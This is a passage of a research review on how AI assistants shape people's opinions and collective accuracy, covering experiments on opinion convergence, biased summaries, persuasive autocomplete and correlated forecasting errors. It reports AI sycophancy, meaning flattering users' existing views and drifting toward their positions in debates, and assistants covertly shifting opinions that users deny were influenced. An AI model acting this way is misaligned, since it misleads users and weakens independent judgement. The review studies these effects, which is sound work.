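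Conlon and Schwardmann had described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap. Only 10.0% predicted a narrowing at least as large as the one that occurred. The experts had just answered questions about sycophancy, which may have made them give it too much weight.

The 0.22 figure may be somewhat too high. Three of the problems offered only two options, and people usually choose the option they lean towards. If a chat made some of them choose at random, the two groups would move closer together. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in these three problems with participants' certainty about which option was better, the gap narrowed by about 0.13 to 0.14 standard deviations. They used this version for the comparison with the experts' predictions.

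### How flattery and convergence can coexist

Conlon and Schwardmann attribute the convergence mainly to the useful information the chatbot gave people. Talking to the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations on the seven problems with a correct answer. If two people start with different estimates of a tax bill and both get closer to the right figure, they usually get closer to each other. Choices also converged more in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts or raised a larger share of opposing arguments, although the researchers did not vary these features at random.

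They also suggest that users expect flattery and adjust for it. Suppose the best amount to put in a share fund is $500, and an assistant shifts its advice by $100 toward what the user already prefers. It tells a bold investor $600 and a cautious one $400. If both investors know about the shift, both can work out that the best amount is $500.

Even people who take the advice literally could converge. If the two investors had planned to invest $800 and $200, following the advice would reduce the gap from $600 to $200. Sycophantic advice drives people apart only if the advice they receive differs by more than their original views did, or if they treat the assistant's encouragement as a reason to go further than they had planned.

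Participants who used AI tools at least weekly converged more than those who used them less often (0.26 versus 0.10 standard deviations). This is consistent with people learning to discount flattery, but regular users may also differ from less frequent users in other ways.

The more sycophantic chatbot produced almost no convergence, so sycophancy does push people apart. But people who used this chatbot did not end up detectably further apart than people who had decided alone (p = 0.34). When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models, each gave more supporting than opposing considerations on average. None was as one-sided as the more sycophantic chatbot, and one-sidedness showed no significant trend since 2024.

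### How much more alike did people become?

The gap between two groups can shrink without individuals becoming more alike. Suppose two people inclined to send a stranger little money would each send $1, and two inclined to send a lot would each send $2. After a chat, the first two send $0.50 and $2, and the other two send $1 and $2.50. The gap between the groups' averages has halved from $1 to $0.50, but the range of the four people's choices has doubled from $1 to $2.

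For two groups of equal size whose averages differ by $d$, the variance of everyone's choices is

$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance within groups} + \frac{d^2}{4}$$

Without a chat, the total variance in Conlon and Schwardmann's units is 1 and $d$ is 1.03. Differences between the groups account for about 0.26 of that variance, and differences between people who lean the same way account for the other 0.74. The ordinary chatbot reduced $d$ to 0.81, which lowers the between-group variance to about 0.16. If the variance within the groups stayed the same, the overall standard deviation fell by only about 5%. It did not fall at all if the standard deviation within each group rose by about 7%.

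These results are also mostly about choices. Only one of the 30 problems tested memory, by asking participants to recall their estimate of a company's value. The researchers also measured a belief by asking participants what proportion of other people had chosen above a certain threshold. The two groups' answers moved closer together by 0.07 to 0.11 standard deviations, depending on the analysis.

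### Political opinions after a conversation

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) measured the spread of opinions directly in *DeliberationBench*. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. About three-quarters of participants discussed a policy topic, such as tax reform or rules for chatbots, and the rest discussed travel. Everyone rated a set of related proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

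The researchers compared the results with those of deliberative polls on the same proposals. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts who disagree. After conversations with a model, average opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls, but the spread of opinions changed differently.

| | Deliberative polls | Conversations with a model |
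|---|---|---|
| Change in standard deviation of opinions | −0.13 | +0.11 on US politics, +0.10 on chatbot policy |
| Change in gap between average Democrat and Republican | −0.31 | +0.03 |

Opinions were more spread out after people talked to a model, but the increase was not significantly larger than in the group that talked about travel (p = 0.07), so the conversation may not have caused it. The change in the partisan gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Conversations with the models changed people's opinions but did not detectably bring them closer together.

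Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models were more sycophantic than people with opposing views would be. They did not test this, but Conlon and Schwardmann's results with a more sycophantic chatbot show that sycophancy can cancel out convergence. The social setting may also matter, because participants in a deliberative poll hear one another's reasons, while people who talk to separate chatbots do not.

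The six models had similar effects on opinions, even though participants rated some of them as more accurate, compelling or enjoyable than others. The models' effects differed significantly on only one of the twelve topics, and that difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for making twelve comparisons. If models do have similar effects, a population will shift in much the same direction whichever company's assistant each person uses. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could have missed modest differences.

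People can also feel less divided without agreeing more. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports an experiment in which some Americans talked to a chatbot that represented the opposing party but agreed with the participants. Afterwards, they felt warmer towards the other party and saw its members' positions as closer to their own, but their own positions did not change substantially. A survey that asked people how divided the country was could therefore show less division even if their opinions were as far apart as before.

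### Accurate history with a political slant

An assistant can influence opinions without discussing them. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 people read about the Seattle General Strike and the 1968 student protests, the same events Karell and colleagues used to test factual recall. Some read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o. The researchers had told GPT-4o either to write as a historian and teacher or to adopt liberal or conservative opinions.

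After each text, participants gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Effect size compared with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

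An effect size of 0.14 is small. If opinions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of GPT-4o's default summaries would be more liberal than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the texts made no difference. The comparison also doesn't show which text was slanted, because neither is a neutral standard.

The results broken down by readers' politics are more informative about convergence. The liberal summaries moved liberal readers by 0.21 points, moderates by 0.18 and conservatives by 0.19, so the distance between the groups barely changed. The conservative summaries significantly affected only conservatives, moving them 0.17 points further to the right. If liberals did not move at all, these summaries widened the gap between liberals and conservatives.

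The default summaries had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when the researchers analysed each group separately. Each group was smaller than the full sample, which makes small effects harder to detect, so it is unclear whether the average shift came from all three groups or mainly from one. The experiment covered only two events, both protests. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to give similar events a liberal framing by default, but they did not test how summaries of those other events affected readers.

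### Opinions that people write with an assistant

In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues published two experiments in *Science Advances* on writing assistants that suggest how to continue a sentence. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. One group wrote alone, a second received suggestions from a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had set up to favour the tests, and a third read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing.

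On a five-point scale, people who had used the assistant later rated their opinion nearly half a point closer to its position than people who had written alone. Reading the list of arguments had a weaker effect. About 30% of those who saw the suggestions accepted none of them, but their opinions shifted too.

The second experiment involved 1,097 people and four topics. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, argued for the liberal side on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms and the conservative side on fracking and voting by felons, according to The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased*. The researchers had asked participants for their opinions weeks earlier. Those who used the assistant moved towards its position, while those who wrote alone did not.

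Dolan reports that telling participants the suggestions were biased, either before writing or immediately afterwards, did not reduce the shift in their opinions. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* adds that people remained susceptible when shown a disclaimer like ChatGPT's about possible mistakes. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

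The Star quotes the researchers as finding that participants "converged toward the platform's position". People can all move towards a position and stay as far apart as before. One reason to expect some narrowing here is that participants who strongly disagreed with the assistant had much more room to move towards its position on the five-point scale than those who already strongly agreed. The second experiment recorded opinions before and after, so researchers could use its data to check whether the standard deviation fell.

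The effect on a whole population would depend on whether everyone's assistant leaned the same way. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Of those who had an assistant, some were given one that argued that it is, and others one that argued the opposite. Both people's writing and the opinions they gave in a later survey shifted toward their assistant's position. Two groups that started with the same views but were given opposing assistants would therefore have moved apart.

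Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify why opinions shift. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, or infer their opinions from it. Alternatively, the assistant's arguments may come to mind more easily when people are asked for their opinions.

Finally, opinions may converge because people draw less on their own memories. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people who write with an assistant stop searching their memories for ideas and instead evaluate and develop the ones it offers. If a thousand people write about the death penalty this way, they may all start from the assistant's point about cruel punishment. Without the assistant, one might have remembered a trial and another a sermon.

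### When the model moves instead

Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, measured how much a conversation changed the positions of both the person and the chatbot. They recruited 266 Americans and assigned each one of 50 everyday controversies, such as whether parents should track children by GPS. Two groups debated the topic for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which started out opposing the participant's view. For one of these groups, GPT-4o also had personal information about the participant. A third group read a single statement opposing their view and could search the web.

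| | Average change in people's opinions | Average change in the model's position |
|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 0.75 | – |
| Debated with the standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Debated with the personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

Opinions were measured on a five-point scale. The debates changed people's opinions only slightly more than reading a statement did, and the differences were not significant. The model's position shifted much more. In the standard debates, the average distance between person and model fell from 3.5 points to 1.7, mostly because the model moved towards the person.

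The comparison group had also read an argument against their view, so the experiment shows only that debating the chatbot had little detectable effect beyond that of a written argument. It didn't compare a debate with no argument at all, so the chatbot may still have influenced people. Members of the comparison group changed their ratings by 0.75 points on average, but this average counts movement in either direction, so some of it could be people answering slightly differently the second time.

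The model's movement towards the user's position matters for convergence because it changes what people read. If one parent supports GPS tracking and another opposes it, and both debate it with the same assistant, each first reads arguments against their own view, which could draw both towards the middle. As the assistant moves towards each parent's position, each reads more in favour of the view they already hold. On average the model ended up near the neutral point rather than on the user's side, so it was no longer pushing the two parents together but not yet pushing them apart.

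Participants noticed that the gap was closing but underestimated how much. They might therefore have mistaken some of the assistant's agreement for independent support. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues suggest that longer use could turn such conversations into an echo chamber, but they did not test this.

### Why some experiments find movement and others do not

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers designed the experiments.

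| Experiment | Direction in which the assistant argued | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Mostly towards each user's own leaning | Decided without a chat |
| Hewitt and colleagues | No assigned direction | Talked to a model about travel |
| Shu and colleagues | The same for everyone who read a given summary | Read Wikipedia |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The same for everyone on a given topic | Wrote alone |
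| Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues | Against each user's initial view | Read an opposing statement |

An assistant that argues in the same direction with everyone can easily shift the average opinion. If it instead argues against each person's view, successful arguments will move people on the two sides in opposite directions, so the average may stay the same while the spread narrows. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues compared how much people's views changed, regardless of direction, so their main result can't show whether the spread narrowed.

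They also had too few participants to rule out a substantial effect. The estimated extra change from a debate with the standard chatbot was 0.12 points, with a standard error of 0.17. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.22 to 0.46. Its upper end is close to the shift that Williams-Ceci and colleagues found, so the two experiments may not contradict each other.

The subject probably matters too. Few people have firm views on how to divide savings in an experiment or how many counting tasks to do for 25 cents each, so a new fact can easily change their choice. By contrast, many have already heard the arguments about taxes or the death penalty. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which standard models had no effect on people's attitudes to four highly polarised political issues. The writing assistants did shift opinions about the death penalty, however,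 perhaps because participants had to write about it rather than just discuss it.

What people do after using the assistant may also affect the result, so an experiment that stops when the chat ends can miss later changes in position. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants talked to a chatbot before discussing an issue with other people. Those whose chatbot had argued against them were more likely to change their position during the discussion than those who had used either of two other chatbots.

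### How long the shifts last

These experiments offer almost no evidence about how long the effects last. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants made their decisions right after chatting, and Shu and colleagues asked for opinions straight after each text. Williams-Ceci and colleagues recorded opinions weeks before the writing task but measured only the short-term effect, and Dolan reports that it is unclear whether the shift lasts for weeks or months. A lasting effect is possible in some cases. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a 2024 paper in *Science* by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. But a conversation meant to refute a particular conspiracy theory is very different from a routine question about a strike.

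Duration would largely determine how much small effects could add up. Karell says in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) that the effects of the historical summaries are modest but could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. Suppose each summary moves a reader's opinion by 0.1 points and a fraction $r$ of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. After many summaries, the total shift approaches

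$$\frac{0.1}{1-r}$$

If half of the accumulated shift remains from one summary to the next, the total never exceeds 0.2 points. If 90% remains, the total approaches a full point, enough to move someone from moderate to somewhat liberal. This assumes that every summary leans the same way and that the tenth influences readers as much as the first. The second assumption is unlikely to hold if readers have already seen the tenth summary's arguments.

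## If everyone uses the same source, what happens to the group's errors?

Groups often act on pooled judgements, such as votes in an election, traders' estimates of a company's value, or households' answers when central banks ask how they expect prices to change. A shared source can make each person's judgement more accurate but the pooled judgement less accurate, because pooling cancels out errors only when people make different ones.

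Suppose a town's railway opened in 1846. One resident guesses 1841 and another guesses 1853. They are wrong by five and seven years, but their average, 1847, is wrong by only one. If both had instead asked an assistant that answered 1848, each would have been wrong by two years. Their average would also have been wrong by two years, even if a thousand more people had given the same answer.

Atwell and Twyman (2023), in *Metawisdom of the Crowd*, explain this trade-off with an identity called the diversity prediction theorem:

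$$(\text{group error})^2 = \text{average squared individual error} - \text{variance of the guesses}$$

The squared error of a group's average guess equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus their variance. For the two residents' own guesses, this is 1 = 37 − 36. With the assistant, it is 4 = 4 − 0. The assistant cut the average individual squared error by 33, but it cut the variance by 36, so the group's squared error rose from 1 to 4.

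When 10,000 people vote on a factual question, each may have a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, about 1,000 of them will be wrong and the majority will almost always be right. If they all copy a source that is wrong 10% of the time, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time. The average number of people who are wrong is 1,000 in both cases.

### How many independent judges is a crowd worth?

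Errors can fail to cancel without being identical. The correlation *r* between two people's errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. If *n* people's errors all have variance σ² and every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(n-1)r]$$

For independent judges it would be σ² divided by their number. The crowd's average is therefore only as good as that of

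$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent judges.

| Number of judges | Worth if *r* = 0 | Worth if *r* = 0.1 | Worth if *r* = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 1.3 |

If judges' errors have correlation *r*, a group of any size is equivalent to at most 1/*r* independent judges, so even a weak correlation makes most of a large crowd redundant. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed more generally that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. The 1/*r* limit assumes that everyone's errors are equally variable, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out.

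In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9% of those.

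Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on this and two similar tasks. That comparison favours people because the answer most of 100 people had given counted as correct. The majority could therefore never be wrong, which limits how closely people's errors could coincide.

### When everyone improves and the group gets worse

Suppose 10,000 people each estimate what percentage of a town's population died in a medieval siege. Their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An assistant gives them all the same answer, and its error has a standard deviation of 4 points. Each person averages their own estimate with the assistant's.

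This halves both errors, so the typical error of one person's new estimate is

$$\sqrt{5^2+2^2} \approx 5.4$$

With the assistant, each person's typical error falls by nearly half. But without it, the average of all 10,000 estimates had a typical error of only 10/√10,000, or 0.1 points. With it, people's own errors still cancel almost completely, but the assistant's 2-point error remains in the average because every estimate includes it.

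| Size of group | Typical error of the average without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

The average gets worse only in groups of 19 or more. A family of five would be more accurate both individually and as a group. The errors of any two users now have a correlation of about 0.14, so the 10,000 people are equivalent to about seven independent judges.

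Individuals could reduce their own error further, to a minimum of 3.7 points, by increasing the assistant's weight to 86%. If everyone did this, the error of the group's average would rise to 3.4 points. Nobody would have a reason to rely on the assistant less, because doing so would increase their own error.

### What the example assumes

Above all, the example assumes that people had no shared bias to begin with. But they might all have seen a film that exaggerates the deaths. If they overestimate by 5 points on average, the average of 10,000 estimates will be wrong by about 5 points, and asking more people won't help. An assistant without this bias would improve the group's estimate, but one that had learned from reviews of the film might overestimate by 5 points too.

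| People's shared bias | Assistant's bias | Group's error without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.4 |

In this example, an unbiased assistant helps the large group once people's shared bias exceeds about 2.3 points. Such biases are common, as the mistake about C-3PO's colour showed, so it is unrealistic to expect a real crowd's error to be as low as 0.1.

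The example also assumes that the assistant makes the same error for everyone. If it made an independent error in each conversation, those errors would cancel too, and the group's error would fall to about 0.05. Real assistants are in between, since they repeat some errors and vary others.

Finally, a group's average helps only if someone calculates it, and in everyday life nobody averages 10,000 people's beliefs about a siege. Someone who asks a friend about the siege gets one person's estimate, which is better if the friend has used the assistant.

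### What happened when people shared an aid

Atwell and Twyman's experiments show how much depends on people's existing biases. In one, they showed people a picture of a glass bowl containing 488 sweets and asked how many there were. Some people saw only the picture, while others also received one of three aids, assigned at random.

| Aid | Average estimate | Error of the average | Typical individual error |
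|---|---|---|---|
| None | 313 | 175 | 267 |
| A ruler beside one sweet | 307 | 181 | 287 |
| The volumes of the bowl and a sweet | 510 | 22 | 295 |
| A larger bowl with a known number of sweets | 471 | 17 | 154 |

People without an aid shared a large bias. The larger bowl mostly corrected it, which improved both individual estimates and the average. The volumes made individual estimates slightly worse, but they made the average much better because users' overestimates and underestimates roughly cancelled out. The effect of the volumes was the reverse of that in the siege example.

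A shared aid can also introduce a bias. In the other experiment, people predicted an American inflation figure that turned out to be 6.8%. On average, they predicted 5.1% without an aid and 11.3% when given a chart of food, energy and other prices. The chart made both the group's average and its members' individual predictions less accurate.

In both experiments, groups whose members chose their own aid were more accurate than groups whose members received one at random. Giving everyone the best aid would have made the groups even more accurate, but nobody could have known in advance which aid was best.

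In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 people forecast the answers to six questions with the help of a language model. Two versions gave forecasting advice, and a weaker model, used for comparison, did not. The advice improved individual accuracy by 24% to 28%, even though the researchers had prompted one of them to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events happen.

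Schoenegger and colleagues expected the advice to make people's forecasts more alike and therefore make the pooled forecasts less accurate, but the data did not consistently support this. Six questions are too few to rule out this effect, because each group has only one pooled forecast per question, however many people contribute to it.

Wrong advice can overturn a correct majority. In *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), people judged health-related statements before and after receiving feedback from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made the feedback wrong for five statements, three of which the majority had judged correctly. The majority changed to the wrong answer on all three when the feedback came with a plausible explanation, but on none when the feedback was only "true" or "false".

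### When people compete for the same things

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) identify another way a more accurate shared source can do harm. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or a shared algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The recruiters are equally accurate and make independent errors. The firms then choose in random order, each hiring its highest-ranked candidate still available.

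If both firms use the algorithm, the second to choose has to take the algorithm's second choice. The second firm's own recruiter would have judged the candidates afresh, and might have noticed a strong one the algorithm had underrated.

The harm depends on two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list is better on average than the second choice on that list. A firm choosing second then prefers an independent ranking to an equally accurate copy of its competitor's.
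- A firm choosing second does better when its competitor used a less accurate ranking, because the competitor is more likely to have left good candidates behind.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if both conditions hold, then however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will adopt regardless of what the other does. The two firms would still hire better people on average if both used recruiters.

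To see why, suppose an algorithm starts out exactly as accurate as the recruiters and gradually improves. At first, a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm prefers its own recruiter, by the first condition. Eventually the algorithm becomes good enough that the firm is indifferent between the two. At that point, if both firms use the algorithm, each does only as well as it would with a recruiter while its competitor used the algorithm. By the second condition, that is worse than if both used recruiters. If the algorithm then improves slightly, both firms will strictly prefer it but still be worse off than they were with recruiters.

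The theorem does not apply to every improvement. If the algorithm is accurate enough, both firms benefit from it. Whether the conditions hold also depends on how errors arise:

| How errors enter a ranking | Do the conditions hold? |
|---|---|
| Rankings become less likely the more pairs of candidates they put in the wrong order (the Mallows model) | Always |
| Random noise, with a Gaussian or Laplacian distribution, affects the estimate of each candidate's quality | Always with three candidates; the first can fail with 15 and Laplacian noise |
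| Each place goes to a candidate drawn at random, with better candidates more likely (the Plackett–Luce model) | No, and sharing an algorithm does no harm |

The loss can be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three candidates, the total quality of the people hired is about 4% lower when firms share an algorithm than when they use recruiters. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk" to overall welfare.

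Memory doesn't involve this kind of competition, because one person can know who the pope is without stopping others from knowing it. The result is more relevant to how people act on an assistant's answers. If ten historians ask the same assistant which unstudied archive is most promising, they may all visit the same one and miss a better one.

### Have forecasters adopted the models' errors?

Forecasting is a good place to look for shared errors because researchers can eventually check the answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) used questions from Metaculus, a website that combines people's estimates of the probability of future events into a community forecast. Spiro asked whether different models make the same forecasting errors, whether those errors have spread to people, and whether people's biases have come to resemble the models'.

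For the first, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a probability for each of 568 yes-or-no questions that already had an answer. The models saw only the question and a description of its background. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, but the average correlation was 0.78 on the 414 questions where Spiro saw no sign of this. By the formula above, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro gives 1.3, which is the most that any number of models with that correlation could be worth.

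However, much of this correlation may come from how Spiro measured errors. An error is the model's probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Both models in a pair therefore have the same outcome subtracted from their forecasts, which makes their errors correlate even if the forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose two people pick probabilities between 0 and 1 at random for a series of coin tosses. The outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and each person's picks have a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is

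$$\frac{1/4}{1/4+1/12} = 0.75$$

The figure of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the models share avoidable mistakes. Spiro compares it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from earlier research that may have measured errors differently. The same calculation for pairs of people answering the same 568 questions would be a fairer comparison. All three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common bias.

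To find out whether the models' errors had spread, Spiro looked at 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. Between the start of November 2022 and February 2023, the community forecasts tended to move towards what the models would later predict (r = 0.20, p = 0.007). But they also moved towards the truth, as forecasts should when more information arrives. After controlling for this, Spiro estimated that the community had moved 2.3% of the way towards the models' forecasts (95% confidence interval −2.7% to 7.3%).

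This is weak evidence that people were unaffected. If the true effect was as large as the estimate, the study had about a 23% chance of detecting it. The second measurement also came as early as two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few forecasters may have been using it and the models whose forecasts Spiro used did not yet exist. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled. Their community forecast had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models, so they had little reason to defer to a model.

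Finally, Spiro sorted questions into five subjects and compared how much people and models overestimated the probability of "yes" in each. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns were very similar (r = 0.87, p = 0.053). On technology questions, for example, people and models both overestimated it by 25 percentage points. Afterwards the patterns were no longer similar (r = −0.28), although the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.92).

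Spiro concludes that the models inherited biases from human writing. That is plausible, but five subjects are very few, and only 16 of the earlier questions were about technology. If unusually many of those happened to resolve as "no", people and models would both look too optimistic even if neither had learned from the other. If Spiro is right, the bottom row of the bias table above is the realistic one, and consulting an assistant would do little to correct people's shared biases and could make people more confident in them.

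### What greater accuracy changes

The models that Spiro tested are old. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots trailed a team of ten professional forecasters by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 2026 gap is well within what chance could produce (p = 0.935), though four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

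Other comparisons give similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* on the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, which both people and bots can enter. On 20 August, a bot was in first place and AI agents held five of the top ten places.

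The best bots are more elaborate than the assistants most people use. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own simpler bots, which combines Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news service, ranked 33rd out of 1,130 in the Spring 2026 Cup.

A shared assistant improves a large group's average only if its accuracy is at least close to that of the average itself, which is usually much better than that of individual members. In the siege example, reducing the assistant's error from 4 points to 1 would still leave the group with an error of 0.5, compared with 0.1 without the assistant. The group would benefit only if the assistant's error fell below about 0.17. The 2026 results are impressive because the bots nearly matched the pooled forecasts of skilled people, which is much harder than beating a typical person. A group that adopted the best bots' forecasts would probably lose little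 accuracy on average, and most groups would gain.

However, greater accuracy does not necessarily make the remaining errors more independent. Kohli compared how the panel of models performed on four tasks with how independent judges of the same ability would have performed.

| Task | Panel's accuracy | Average correlation of errors | Shortfall in accuracy compared with independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
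| Sentence pairs, first set | 72% | 0.39 | 22 points |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 78% | 0.35 | 14 points |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 89% | 0.33 | 8 points |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 93% | 0.44 | 7 points |

The shortfall was smaller on tasks where the panel was more accurate, mainly because there were fewer errors left to correct, and the correlation was not consistently lower on those tasks. Adding more bots doesn't solve the problem either. In spring 2026, Metaculus found that teams of two to ten bots did slightly better than the top bot alone, but much larger teams did worse, partly because they included weaker bots.

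A more accurate assistant gives fewer wrong answers, but each remaining error can still reach everyone who asks. Fewer people may notice the error, because they have little reason to check a source that is nearly always right.

AI forecasters may also depend on the crowds they are replacing. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters see the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on events. *The copier line*, a 2026 analysis, found that none of 527 forecasters on the benchmark demonstrably beat the price they saw. If bettors began to follow AI forecasts, the price would give AI systems less independent information.

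Forecasters who are all wrong find out once the election is held or the inflation figure is published. But if an assistant gives a million people the wrong death toll for a medieval siege, no later event will reveal the error.

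## What happens when assistants learn from the people they have influenced?

An assistant might give a user the wrong death toll for a medieval siege, and the user might repeat it on a local history website. If a company later trained a new model on that page, the model would be more likely to give the same figure, and more users would repeat it. This is a feedback loop, in which an assistant learns from people whose views it has already influenced.

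What an assistant tells people can get back to it through web pages. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) cites an estimate that about a third of newly published web text is AI-generated or AI-assisted. An assistant that searches the web can find a wrong figure as soon as someone publishes it. Companies also train assistants on people's judgements of their answers. Filtering out AI-generated text would not fully stop this feedback. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article by hand. A detector would pass the article, although its content came from ChatGPT.

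### An assistant that averages its users' beliefs

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies the loop mathematically by adding an assistant to the DeGroot model, a standard model of social influence. Each person starts with an estimate of some quantity and receives no further evidence. The estimates are right on average, and their errors are independent. In every round, people replace their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates around them.

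Let $p_i(t)$ be person $i$'s belief in round $t$ and $a(t)$ the assistant's answer. From the first round on, they change as follows:

$$a(t+1)=\rho\,a(t)+(1-\rho)\sum_i \alpha_i\,p_i(t)$$

$$p_i(t+1)=(1-\beta_i)\sum_j T_{ij}\,p_j(t)+\beta_i\,a(t)$$

The training weight $\alpha_i$ is how much person $i$ counts in the assistant's training data, and the weights add up to 1. Persistence, $\rho$, is how much of its previous answer the assistant keeps, so the assistant updates faster when $\rho$ is low. Reliance, $\beta_i$, is how much weight person $i$ gives the assistant, and $T_{ij}$ is the share of person $i$'s remaining weight that goes to person $j$.

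Everyone eventually reaches the same belief. The learning gap is the distance between that belief and the plain average of the original estimates, which is the best estimate the group could make from its evidence.

Suppose A thinks 10 people died in a flood and B thinks nobody did. Each gives the other's view the same weight as their own. A writes more online, so the training weights are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Reliance is 0.3 and persistence is 0.5.

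| Round | A and B | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 and 0 | – |
| 1 | 5 and 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 5.9 and 5.9 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 6.08 and 6.08 | 6.2 |
| Eventually | 6.125 and 6.125 | 6.125 |

Without the assistant, A and B would have stayed at 5. With it, they settle on 6.125, so the learning gap rises from 0 to 1.125. The assistant had no evidence of its own and moved the consensus only by counting A's estimate more heavily than B's.

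Everyone in this model ends up with the same belief, whether or not there is an assistant. The model can therefore show how assistants change that belief, but not whether they make people's beliefs more alike.

### When the assistant helps

An assistant can also correct an imbalance that already exists. Suppose 200 people live on the north bank of a river and 100 on the south bank. The northerners' estimates average 10 deaths and the southerners' average 0, so the best estimate is 6.67. Two people on the same bank are four times as likely to be in contact as two people on opposite banks. Without an assistant, the town settles on 7.5, because northerners hear mostly from one another and southerners also hear a good deal from northerners.

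The formula that Acemoglu and colleagues derive for the consensus gives these results when reliance is again 0.3 and persistence 0.5:

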